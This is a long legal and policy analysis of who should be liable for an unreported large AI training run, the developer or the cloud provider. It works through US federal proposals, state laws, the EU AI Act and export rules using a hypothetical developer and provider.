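# Who Should Be Liable for an Unreported AI Training Run: The Developer, the Cloud Provider or Both

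## Who trains, who hosts and who could report?

Developers make AI models by training them, and the largest training runs need so much computing power that few organizations can carry one out. Lawmakers in the United States and elsewhere have considered requiring someone to report these runs to the government. They need to decide in advance who is responsible for reporting. The obvious candidate is the developer, the person or company that decides to train the model and directs the work. But many developers train on machines that belong to another company, the infrastructure provider (or "provider"), which may have known what its customer was doing or might have been able to find out. Lawmakers therefore have to choose whether to penalize the developer, the provider or both when a run goes unreported.

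### What a training run is, and how to measure one

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. The weights start out close to random. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually came next, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly. A large run repeats this with new batches for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialized chips working in sync. Developers usually then train the model further, on selected examples or by trial and error on tasks, so where a run ends is partly a matter of definition.

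Training a model is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, and the size of a run is usually measured by its total number of operations. Laws that single out the largest models set a threshold in the same unit. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's new AI statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

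Total operations are a better measure of a training run than chips or dollars, because a chip count leaves out how long the chips ran and prices change from one contract to the next. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, give two reasons for preferring total operations. More computation has typically meant a more capable model, and providers can easily calculate the number from the chip-hours they bill (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour). A developer can also estimate the total before the run begins, when there is no model to test. But the total is only a proxy for a model's abilities. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so Egan and Heim want the government to revisit any threshold periodically.

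A reporting duty of this kind gives officials information they would otherwise lack. They learn that a particular company is building a model of a certain size while there is still time to ask questions, though the developer does not need their permission to train. Egan and Heim expect such information to show the government who is working at the frontier, warn it of sudden advances, and let it check whether leading companies keep their voluntary commitments. The reports are much less useful if they are incomplete. A developer that files willingly would probably have told officials about the run if asked. The main advantage of having someone else who could report is that the run officials most want to know about may well be one its developer wants to keep secret.

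### Five ways to get the computers

Whether there is somebody else, and what they know, depends on how the developer came by its chips.

Some developers own the computing they use for training. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs, in data centers it runs. Nobody outside the company needs to know the purpose of the run, the number of operations or the name of the responsible company. A duty that fell only on companies supplying computing to others would miss such a run. Egan and Heim noticed this gap and suggest a wider definition of "compute provider" that could include a company's in-house machines once these are powerful enough to pass the threshold. A large technology company would then have to keep records on itself. This would formally close the gap, but there would still be no second company that could report the run.

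Other developers rent computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets much of its computing from Amazon and Google. This arrangement is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and run their own choice of software on it. The developer knows what it is training, on what data and how long it plans to continue. The provider knows who holds the account, who pays, which chips the customer used and for how many hours, but it does not ordinarily read the customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on how compute providers could help regulate AI, argues that they hardly need to, because they already have most of the non-confidential information needed to work out the type of workload (training a large model, say, or answering users' questions) and how much computation it has used. If that is right, a provider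 that does not know about a training run has often chosen not to find out. But if none of its engineers has looked, the provider does not know about the run, even if it holds data that would reveal it.

When a reseller buys computing from a provider and sells it on to its own customers, the information needed to report a training run is split between the two companies. The provider runs the chips and can measure the work, but the name on its contract is the reseller's. The reseller knows the customer but may be unable to see what the machines are doing. Unless the two share what they know, neither may realize that there is anything to report. Microsoft has done something close to reselling by renting chips from CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, partly to meet the needs of OpenAI. Intermediaries already make work harder for the officials who enforce export controls. *November 2026 US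 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped provide restricted chips to China. That dispute is about who may have the chips, not about reporting training runs, but it involves the same difficulty of seeing past the direct customer.

A developer can also buy its own machines and put them in another company's building, an arrangement called colocation. The translation company DeepL, for example, keeps an Nvidia cluster at EcoDataCenter, a data center business in Sweden. The landlord sells floor space, electricity and cooling. It knows its tenant's name and can read the power meter. A big cluster is hard to overlook, since 50,000 chips that draw 700 watts each need 35 megawatts, excluding cooling. But the landlord does not bill for chip-hours and has no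 software on the machines, and it cannot reliably tell from power use alone whether the tenant is training a model or running a busy chatbot. The landlord is not a provider under the definition used here, because the computing power comes from the tenant's own equipment.

In the last arrangement, the developer pays partly with credits that the cloud company gave it as part of an investment. Part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, for example, was credits for its Azure cloud. The provider has the same technical records as in an ordinary rental, but it is likely to know more than an ordinary provider because, as an investor, it may also have seen the developer's plans and forecasts of its computing needs. Its stake in the developer also gives it a reason to prefer that an awkward report not be filed. A rule that identified large customers by how much cash they paid would not cover this developer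 unless it counted credits as payment.

### Liability for a report that nobody filed

If a party is liable for something, a court or an agency can make it pay a penalty, compensate somebody or change what it does. Under strict liability, a party is liable if the forbidden thing happened, however careful it was. Under negligence, it is liable only if it took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken. Suppose a customer lies convincingly to its cloud provider about what it is running. Under strict liability, the provider would still be liable for the missing report. Under negligence, it would be liable only if a reasonable company would have seen through the lie or checked.

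Penalizing an act is different from penalizing a failure to report it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Depositing $12,000 in honestly earned cash is legal, and the bank breaks the law only if it doesn't report the deposit. Training a very large model is also legal, and would remain so under a reporting statute.

This has an awkward consequence for the size of any penalty. Most unreported runs would probably hurt nobody, and what the government loses is the chance to look. The harm done by the finished model is therefore a poor guide to what the missing report should cost. (Someone whom the model does injure may have a separate claim, with or without a report.)

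A statute that said only that "large training runs must be reported" would leave an agency with nobody to fine, because it would not say who had to report them. When a run goes unreported, the developer did not report it, but neither did the cloud provider, the landlord, the electricity company or anyone else in the country. Not reporting a run is a violation only for those with a legal duty to report it.

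### What US law requires in December 2026

No US law in force in December 2026 makes anyone tell a government that a large training run has begun.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, demanded information from developers of the most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry. Boak (2024) reported the start of that scheme in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A separate Commerce Department rule for cloud providers, published in 2024, is still a proposal.

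The federal government's current measures are mostly voluntary, and most address matters other than reporting training runs. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed an accord with Trump that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. Attempts to pass binding safeguards stalled in Congress the same month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is building a reporting system for AI labs, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes it as an early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting. A federal framework for reviewing models before release, covered in July in *White House reportedly approaches final framework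 for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), was also voluntary, at least in name. The bill described in *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) would make developers report dangerous capabilities, which they learn about from testing a model, not from starting to train one.

One new federal rule does affect data centers, but it imposes a licensing requirement rather than a reporting duty. Since November 19, 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote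 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), measures processing capacity, not the number of operations in a particular run. A data center could therefore exceed the threshold without training anything, and an American developer could train an enormous model in Ohio without triggering the rule.

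The states have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties, all of which fall on developers:

- to publish a framework for managing risk
- to post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties
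- to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- to report critical safety incidents

None of these is a notice that training has started. The report on a new model comes closest, but the developer can wait to issue it until the model is ready for outsiders to use.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will come closer to requiring developers to report training runs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has a section headed "Large frontier developer disclosure". Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large developer must file a statement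 with the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, information about its owners. The state will therefore know which large companies develop, deploy or operate frontier models there, but those details don't include when a training run began or how big it was.

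Congress could still override the state laws. The technology industry wants a single national rulebook but has so far failed to get one through the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

### Developer D and provider P

No such duty exists yet, so examining who should be liable for breaking it requires a hypothetical case. Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring that every training run above 10^26 operations be reported to the government. Developer D, an American company, rents 50,000 chips directly from provider P, an American cloud company, for 60 days and uses them to train one model. The run passes the threshold, which requires each chip to average about 386 trillion operations a second, and nobody reports it.

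D knows everything the report would have contained. P knows that D had 50,000 chips for 1,440 hours, or 72 million chip-hours. At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour, the bill comes to $144 million, so P almost certainly noticed such a large customer. But P may well not have known what D was doing with the chips, since D could have used them to run a finished model for millions of users, or to train a dozen smaller models that each stayed under the threshold.

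The case is meant to leave several facts open. D may have hidden the run, miscounted, or assumed that P would file. P may have asked D what the chips were for and received a false answer, or may never have asked. D may also have said at the outset that it would stop at half the threshold, then continued past that point while P's meters kept counting.

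## What did the 2024 Commerce proposal require of cloud providers?

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that is the most detailed federal attempt to make cloud companies report their customers' training runs. Commerce never finished it. The rule would have required the provider to file reports, but only about foreign customers. Because D is an American company, it could have trained its model on P's chips without anyone having to report the run to Commerce. Both the provider's duty to file and the limit to foreign customers came from the two presidential orders behind the proposal.

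### From hackers to training runs

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), on January 19, 2021. The order addresses hacking and does not mention AI training. Foreign attackers were renting American servers, using them to steal data, and moving to new ones before investigators could get records about the old ones. Trump directed the commerce secretary to propose rules under which US cloud providers would verify foreign customers' identities and record how they paid and which internet addresses they connected from. A second set of rules would let the secretary restrict accounts linked to countries or persons involved in hacking.

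Commerce invited early comments in September 2021 and received 21, but it had not proposed a rule when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(c) of the order introduced the training reports. It told Commerce to propose rules making US providers report any foreign person who transacted with them to train a large model that could help with hacking. Providers would also have to cut off foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to the resellers' customers.

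Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that gives the president wide powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. President Obama declared the emergency used here in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Biden reported a new order under that emergency to Congress on the day he issued Order 14110 (White House, *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2023).

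This legal basis explains why the proposal covered only foreign customers. IEEPA is poorly suited to regulating a deal between two American companies. For American developers, Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act and required the developers themselves to report. When the developer was foreign, Biden put the duty on the cloud provider, presumably because Commerce can compel an American cloud company much more easily than a laboratory in another country.

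Commerce combined the identity checks and the training reports in one proposal. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in the official notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that between 25 and 1,837 companies might have to comply. The low figure covers a core group of cloud providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the agency thought most of them did not resell cloud computing.

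### What counts as a covered transaction

Proposed section 7.308(a), reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require a US cloud provider to report whenever it has "knowledge" of a "covered transaction". This means a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a certain kind of large model.

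"Transaction" means any transfer of value, proposed or completed, and includes investments. A deal can therefore be reportable before any chip has started work.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US person, and US persons include companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States. The proposal also covers transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. If a Delaware subsidiary rents chips to train a model for its French parent, the transaction is covered even though the customer is American.

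Section 7.302 of the proposal partly undoes this. Once a provider has verified that a customer and its beneficial owners (individuals who control it or own at least 25 percent) are all US persons, the section exempts the account from every other requirement in the subpart, including the training reports. So if an American contractor with American owners trained a model for a foreign client, the transaction would meet the definition in section 7.308, but the provider would not have to report it. Commerce would have needed to resolve this conflict before finishing the rule.

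A model would trigger a report, roughly, if it was large and could help somebody carry out hacking or other malicious activity online. Part of the definition concerns capabilities, such as discovering software vulnerabilities or selecting targets for an attack, which a provider could hardly judge from outside and nobody can judge before training. In practice, the test was therefore to be a set of technical conditions that Commerce would publish later and update as the technology changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that the amount of computation might be one of them. Order 14110 contained a temporary test based on 10^26 operations, but the proposed rule gave no number, so a provider in 2024 could not have worked out which customers it would have to report.

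The phrase "could result" causes more trouble because anyone who rents 50,000 modern chips for 60 days could use them for a very large training run, whatever they plan to do. Taken literally, it would require P to report every foreign customer that rents enough capacity, including one that only wants to run a chatbot. The knowledge requirement would exclude few of these customers, since P knows the size of its own contracts. Commerce probably meant something narrower. It asked for comments on warning signs that should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model, and it would not have needed such signs if capacity alone were enough.

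### Fifteen days from when?

Suppose D is a Canadian company, not an American one, so its contract with P can be a covered transaction. D signs on March 1 and tells P it will use the chips to serve a finished model. On April 20, P's engineers work out that D is training a new model and will pass the threshold. When is P's report due?

Paragraph (a) makes the duty depend on knowledge, which in this proposal means awareness of a fact or of a high probability that it is true. On that basis, P's 15 days run from April 20 to May 5. But paragraph (c), which sets the deadlines, gives a provider 15 calendar days from when the covered transaction occurs *or* from when the provider or reseller knows of it, and does not settle which date prevails. If the 15 days run from the contract, the report was due on March 16, five weeks before P found out.

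The more lenient reading is better because, if P owes no report until it has knowledge, the date of the transaction can only matter when P knows the facts from the start. But other parts of the proposal support the stricter reading. A provider must forward a foreign reseller's report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction, regardless of when anyone learned of it, so if the reseller finds out on day 40, the provider is already late. In the notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security also described the violation as failing to inform Commerce of a transaction that the provider "knows or should know" about, which sounds more like a negligence standard than a knowledge standard.

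Under paragraph (c), a provider's deadline can start running based on its reseller's knowledge alone, so the provider could miss the deadline because of something it didn't know.

### What goes into the report

The provider's report has two parts. The first identifies the foreign customer, with its address, its ultimate owner, its means of payment, its contact details and the internet addresses from which it uses the account. The second describes the run:

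- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip
- policies for storing and protecting the trained weights
- any security incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to model weights or source code

P already has most of the first part, and it can estimate the operations from the chip-hours it bills. It would have to ask D for the planned dates, and probably about past thefts of D's weights. Section 7.308 doesn't oblige D to answer, so P would have to require answers in its contract. P must also certify that the report is "true, correct, and complete". Some of what P certifies would come from D, and industry groups wanted protection for providers that relied on such information. The i2Coalition, in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked Commerce to let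 providers rely on customers' certifications about their models.

If P learns that its report was wrong when filed, it has 15 days to send a corrected one. It also has 15 days to answer any follow-up questions from Commerce. The training can continue in the meantime, because section 7.308 does not require anyone to wait for approval.

Commerce expected providers to need only between a day and a week of a manager's time per year to take in, review and submit reports from resellers and reports on training runs. This estimate leaves out the time a provider would spend finding out which of its customers were training large models, which is probably the harder job.

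### Resellers

Under the proposal, a cloud provider that sells computing to a foreign reseller would have to make the reseller report covered transactions to the provider, and then pass those reports to Commerce. The provider could not supply the reseller without making "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the reseller complies.

If a cloud provider finds signs that a reseller has failed to report, it must first notify the reseller and ask for written proof that it has complied or fixed the problem. If further evidence shows that the reseller still isn't complying, the provider must suspend service until it receives adequate assurances of future compliance. In effect, the provider has to enforce the rules against a company that Commerce may have no easy way to fine.

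Commerce treats an American reseller differently, as a provider in its own right. If P sells to an American reseller that sells to the Canadian D, both American companies must report once they have knowledge. Section 7.308 does not make one company's report count for the other, so it would be safest for both to file. A foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company is not a US provider under the proposal, but a foreign branch is part of one.

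### The rule's four examples

Commerce illustrated covered transactions with four short cases. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the planned model meets the technical conditions, so the provider has to report. The Canadian D's case would have been the same if D had been honest with P from the start.

In the second example, an American company buys shares in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own computing infrastructure, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train a covered model. The investment itself is a covered transaction, which matters because a developer spending credits may pay its provider little cash. The report could also be due soon after the deal closes, perhaps months before the run begins. The investor has probably seen the developer's plans before buying the shares,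 so it would have trouble denying that it knew about the planned run.

In the third example, an American company agrees to train a model for a foreign one, and the agreed specifications fall short of the technical conditions. After training has started, changes to the procedure or new insights into the model's abilities give the American company reason to believe that the model will meet those conditions. The transaction becomes covered at that point. The American company can see the change because it is doing the training, but P only rents out chips and might see only that a customer is using them for longer than planned.

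In the last example, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on a cluster in somebody else's building. The company is responsible for the report, and Commerce gave the building's owner no duty. That seems right, since space and electricity alone do not meet the proposal's definition of infrastructure as a service.

But these last two examples don't fit well with the rest of section 7.308. Paragraph (a) binds only US *providers*, and a contractor that trains models to order may not rent computing to anyone. The examples describe the contractor only as a "U.S. person". Commerce either assumed that the contractor was also a provider or wanted to cover contractors generally and did not adjust the definition. If the examples are correct, the duty falls on whoever carries out the training for the foreign client, and that company is closer to a developer than to a company that rents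 out chips.

None of the four examples involves a foreign developer that installs its own machines in a rented American building. In that case, no one, including the landlord, appears to have to file a report, because no one is selling the developer computing power.

### An exemption that stops short of training reports

Under section 7.306, providers could have applied to the commerce secretary for an exemption from much of the proposal. To qualify, a provider would have needed a good program for deterring abuse of its services. The program had to identify warning signs of hacking, detect them, respond to them and stay up to date, and senior management or the board had to approve it. The secretary would have had to consult the defense and homeland security secretaries, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence before granting an exemption, and could have revoked it at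 any time.

An exempt provider would no longer have to run the prescribed identity checks or certify them to Commerce each year. But the secretary could not exempt anyone from section 7.308 or the penalties in section 7.309, so even a provider with a strong program against hackers would still have to report every covered training run to Commerce. That makes some sense, because a program that looks for stolen passwords and suspicious logins may miss a customer who is training a very large model but shows neither sign.

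As an odd side effect of the exemption, exempt providers would still have to report training runs but would not have to explain how they look for them. That explanation is part of the annual certification, which they would skip. In it, a provider describes the tools it uses to detect covered training runs and its procedures for identifying foreign customers who want to carry them out.

### Penalties under section 7.309

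Section 7.309 makes it a violation to fail to submit a required report, to fail to suspend a reseller when the rule requires it, or to make false statements to Commerce. It also prohibits helping or encouraging violations. Civil penalties apply to any person who violates these prohibitions, attempts or conspires to do so, or "knowingly causes" a violation. Criminal penalties apply only if the person acted willfully, and the maximum is a fine of $1 million, 20 years in prison for an individual, or both.

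The civil maximum can be much larger. It is the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the underlying transaction. At the assumed $2 per chip-hour, the Canadian D's contract with P is worth $144 million, so the maximum is $288 million. The contract's value would set the limit for any run large enough to report. Before inflation, the $250,000 figure would matter only for contracts worth less than $125,000, which at the same price would rent D's 50,000 chips for an hour and a quarter.

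This is the maximum penalty, and Commerce could ask for far less. It has to give written notice, and the company then has 30 days to argue that it should not pay. But the maximum depends on the provider's revenue from the deal, whether or not the missing report mattered. It also depends on how the parties write their contract. If D had rented the same chips for a full year and used 60 days for the run, the contract would be worth $876 million. Commerce could argue for a maximum of about $1.75 billion, and P would answer that only the 60 days count.

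The investor in the second example faces a similar uncertainty. Suppose it invests $1 billion in a foreign developer, $300 million of it in credits. Twice the transaction's value is $2 billion if the transaction is the whole investment, or $600 million if it is just the credits.

### Can Commerce penalize a developer that lied?

Section 7.308 does not require D to file anything, so Commerce could not fine D simply because no report arrived. Commerce would have to use one of the broader prohibitions in section 7.309, and how well those work depends on what P did because of D's lie.

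In the easy case, D falsely tells P that nobody has ever stolen D's model weights, and P repeats this in its report. Section 7.309 prohibits false statements made "directly or indirectly through any other person", which closely describes D's conduct.

The case is harder if D's lies keep P from filing at all, because Commerce then receives no false statement. The same clause also prohibits concealing material facts from Commerce in connection with compliance, and a government lawyer could argue that D hid the run from Commerce by hiding it from P. D would reply that it had no duty to tell Commerce anything, and either side might win.

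The clause on knowingly causing a violation looks more promising, but it applies only if there was a violation. If P had no knowledge of the run, it owed no report under paragraph (a), so D did not cause a violation. A convincing lie might therefore protect both companies, while a lie that left P aware of a high probability of training would expose both. The answer changes if the deadline runs from the transaction regardless of what P knew, because P would then be in violation and D would have knowingly caused it. That reading of paragraph (c) is the harshest on an innocent provider, but it also best lets Commerce reach a dishonest developer.

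The prohibition on aiding and abetting covers only support for an act prohibited by a "direction, determination, or condition" issued under the rule. Unlike the first prohibition in section 7.309, it does not mention "regulations", so it would cover helping P defy a specific instruction from Commerce but probably not helping P miss an ordinary report. The criminal clause covers willful aid to any violation on the list, but it too applies only if P has committed one. If P knew about the run and agreed with D not to report it, both would be liable for conspiracy.

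Section 7.309 also refers to the general federal crime of making false statements, which carries up to five years in prison and applies to any matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. Prosecutors would not need to prove that P had violated anything. They would still have to show that what D told P, a private company, was part of a federal matter, which would be easier if P had explained that it was asking because of the reporting rule.

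Commerce could have avoided most of this by requiring customers to answer their provider's questions truthfully and penalizing those who didn't. The proposal deals clearly with a provider that knows about a training run and doesn't report it, but it is much less clear about a developer that deceives its provider, even though the developer is more to blame.

### What happened to the proposal

Comments closed on April 29, 2024. Some opposed the whole effort, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the government to revise or rescind Order 13984 itself. Commerce had not finalized the proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2024), by January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked Order 14110, and it has not done so since.

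Order 13984 is still in effect. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), Trump extended the 2015 emergency for a year beyond April 1, 2026 and listed Order 13984 among the steps taken under it. Because that order first called for the identity checks and the power to restrict particular foreign accounts, Commerce could return to both. The checks on resellers' customers are somewhat less secure because the explicit demand for them came from Order 14110, though Order 13984 also mentions people who sublease cloud services.

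The instruction to create the training reports, however, was in Order 14110. One can argue that Order 13984 authorizes them by itself. It lets the commerce secretary use the president's IEEPA powers as necessary to carry out the order's purposes, and IEEPA allows the government to demand reports on transactions it can regulate. If foreigners might use American cloud services to train a model that automates hacking, a report on the training could help prevent the abuse that Trump was worried about in 2021.

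The argument that Order 13984 doesn't cover the training reports is stronger. The order is meant to identify customers and deter hackers, and it describes its own authority as a power to require record-keeping. A foreign company that trains a large model hasn't attacked anyone, and a duty to alert the government goes well beyond keeping records that investigators can request later. Commerce's own notice also traces the training reports to section 4.2(c) of Order 14110, not to Order 13984, and a company fighting a penalty would quote that passage in court.

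Commerce has dealt with foreign use of American chips through export licensing. Morrison Foerster explains that under the department's November 2026 rule, data centers that already provided significant computing to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a license or face possible export restrictions. Reviving the training reports would require a separate step, and the safest would be a new presidential order. That order could be short because the 2015 emergency is still in force. But if it relied on IEEPA again, it would still be an awkward basis for a report on the American D.

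## How do other rules and bills divide the duty?

The 2024 cloud proposal would not have covered D's run because D is American. Other laws and proposals would apply to D, P or the companies that sold P its chips. Some put the whole duty on the developer, some also put it on whoever owns or operates the machines, and the newest federal rule regulates chip shipments. They also differ in what triggers the duty, which matters because D and P could fully comply with several of them without anyone telling the government about the run.

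### The developer alone

The European Union's AI Act contains the duty closest to the one in the hypothetical American statute. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model meeting the Act's test for "systemic risk", or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that a model meets the test once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

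The Act makes the "provider" responsible, meaning the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A cloud company that only rents out chips is not a provider in this sense. Under the Act, if a contractor trains a model for a client that will sell it, the client must give the notice, whereas in the examples that accompanied Commerce's cloud proposal, the contractor had to report.

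D's run would pass 10^25 operations after six days, but the two-week notice period would probably start much earlier. According to the Act's preamble, developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. If D settled its plans on January 10 and began training on March 1, its notice would be due on January 24, five weeks before the run. So if D intends to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the European Commission of a run in the United States, even though it need not report that run to any American agency.

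The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks this rule up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also classify an unreported model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The cloud provider doesn't have to notify the Commission and can't be fined if the developer fails to do so.

This arrangement is simple because only the company with all the facts can be at fault. But it gives the Commission little chance of discovering a secret run during training. Outsiders can notice a model once its developer releases it, but by then the training is over. A developer that will never offer its model on the European market can also ignore the duty.

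California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cover only developers, and both reserve their fullest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The developer and the owner of the cluster

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a second reporting rule, this time under the Defense Production Act, which let it cover American companies. An American company would have had to notify Commerce every quarter if it had done either of two things or planned to within six months:

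- train a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, build or possess a computing cluster above a certain size

A cluster was large enough if its machines were connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training. After a company sent a notice, Commerce would send it questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Commerce expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

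Under this proposal, D would report its run, and P would report its cluster if it was large enough. P's report would not have to identify D or describe what D was doing, and Commerce could not penalize P for D's failure to file. But officials would learn from P's report where a cluster capable of such a run was located, and could then ask who was using it. The burden on P would be fairly light, because it can count its own chips without investigating any customer.

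A training run can pass the run threshold on a cluster that falls below the cluster threshold. Suppose D's 50,000 chips are Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Their combined peak is about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second, half the cluster threshold. Even in faster 8-bit arithmetic, they reach only 9.9 × 10^19, just short of it. If P's cluster contains no other chips, P has nothing to report, although D can pass the run threshold on it in 60 days. Catching every run would require a much lower cluster threshold, since a small cluster can reach any total if it runs for long enough.

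The quarterly schedule leaves another gap. If D decided on the run just after one filing and finished it within 60 days, its next filing would not be due until the run was over. Officials might then have no chance to ask questions during training.

The penalties were also small. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who willfully fails to provide required information risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. For a company spending $144 million on chips, the fine is trivial, though the threat of prison might worry the executive responsible for the report. Under the cloud proposal, by contrast, P's maximum civil penalty for failing to report the Canadian D's run was $288 million. Commerce had proposed far heavier fines for a provider that failed to report a foreign customer's run than for an American developer that failed to report its own. The difference came from the underlying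 statutes and probably doesn't reflect a judgment about who is more to blame.

Commerce never finished this rule either. It too depended on Executive Order 14110, now revoked.

### The developer and the operator of the cluster

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill gave cluster operators more duties than any other measure discussed here. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. D's run, at $144 million, would have met both conditions.

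The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, whatever the customer was actually doing with it. P would have had to adopt written policies to do the following:

- collect the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check the information again before each later use on that scale
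- record the internet addresses from which the customer worked and the time of each access
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models

SB 1047's trigger is about as broad as the phrase "could result" in Commerce's cloud proposal, and it would have covered every customer with a big enough contract. The breadth is less of a problem in SB 1047, because a customer running a large chatbot would only have had to answer some questions. The cloud provider would have given the government the customer's name only if the attorney general asked for the records.

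The shutdown requirement is harder to interpret. P had to be able to stop D's work, but the section on operators did not specify when P should do so. Being able to stop a run did not necessarily entitle P to stop it, so P might have had to write its own conditions into its contract with D or wait for a court order.

Before training, D had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general. In practice this would have warned the state that a large run was likely, but the protocol was a plan for managing risks and did not have to give a start date. If D skipped the protocol, P's records would have helped an investigator who already suspected something, but the bill did not require P to alert the state.

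An operator that violated its duties could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations. D's maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation, or $14.4 million, and 30 percent for a later one. But that penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. So P could have owed a small penalty for careless record-keeping even if nothing bad had happened, while D could have omitted its protocol and avoided the larger penalty because the model had hurt nobody. (The attorney general could also have asked a court to order D to comply.)

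If D had lied convincingly to P about its purpose, P would probably not have been liable under the bill. The bill required P to collect the information and make an assessment, and P could have done both reasonably and still reached the wrong conclusion. The bill is therefore more lenient toward an honest operator than the stricter reading of Commerce's deadline, under which P could be late before it knew it had anything to report.

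Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost, without considering whether anyone would use them in risky settings. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed a year later, does not cover operators at all, though their duties were not his main objection.

### The chip supplier and the data center

The export rule in force since November 19, 2026, codified at 15 CFR 744.24, regulates data centers through the companies that supply their chips. It licenses hardware and does not require anyone to report a training run.

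The license requirement covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. It applies if the data center's customer, or the customer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China or another country on the rule's list. A Dutch subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. The requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so selling through a reseller doesn't avoid it. Commerce reviews each application case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

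This rule has no exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, though export rules often do. Morrison Foerster notes that a covered American chip stays covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also calls for suppliers and data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer. This know-your-customer duty mainly concerns the customer's identity and ownership, and the data center doesn't have to ask how many operations the customer plans to perform.

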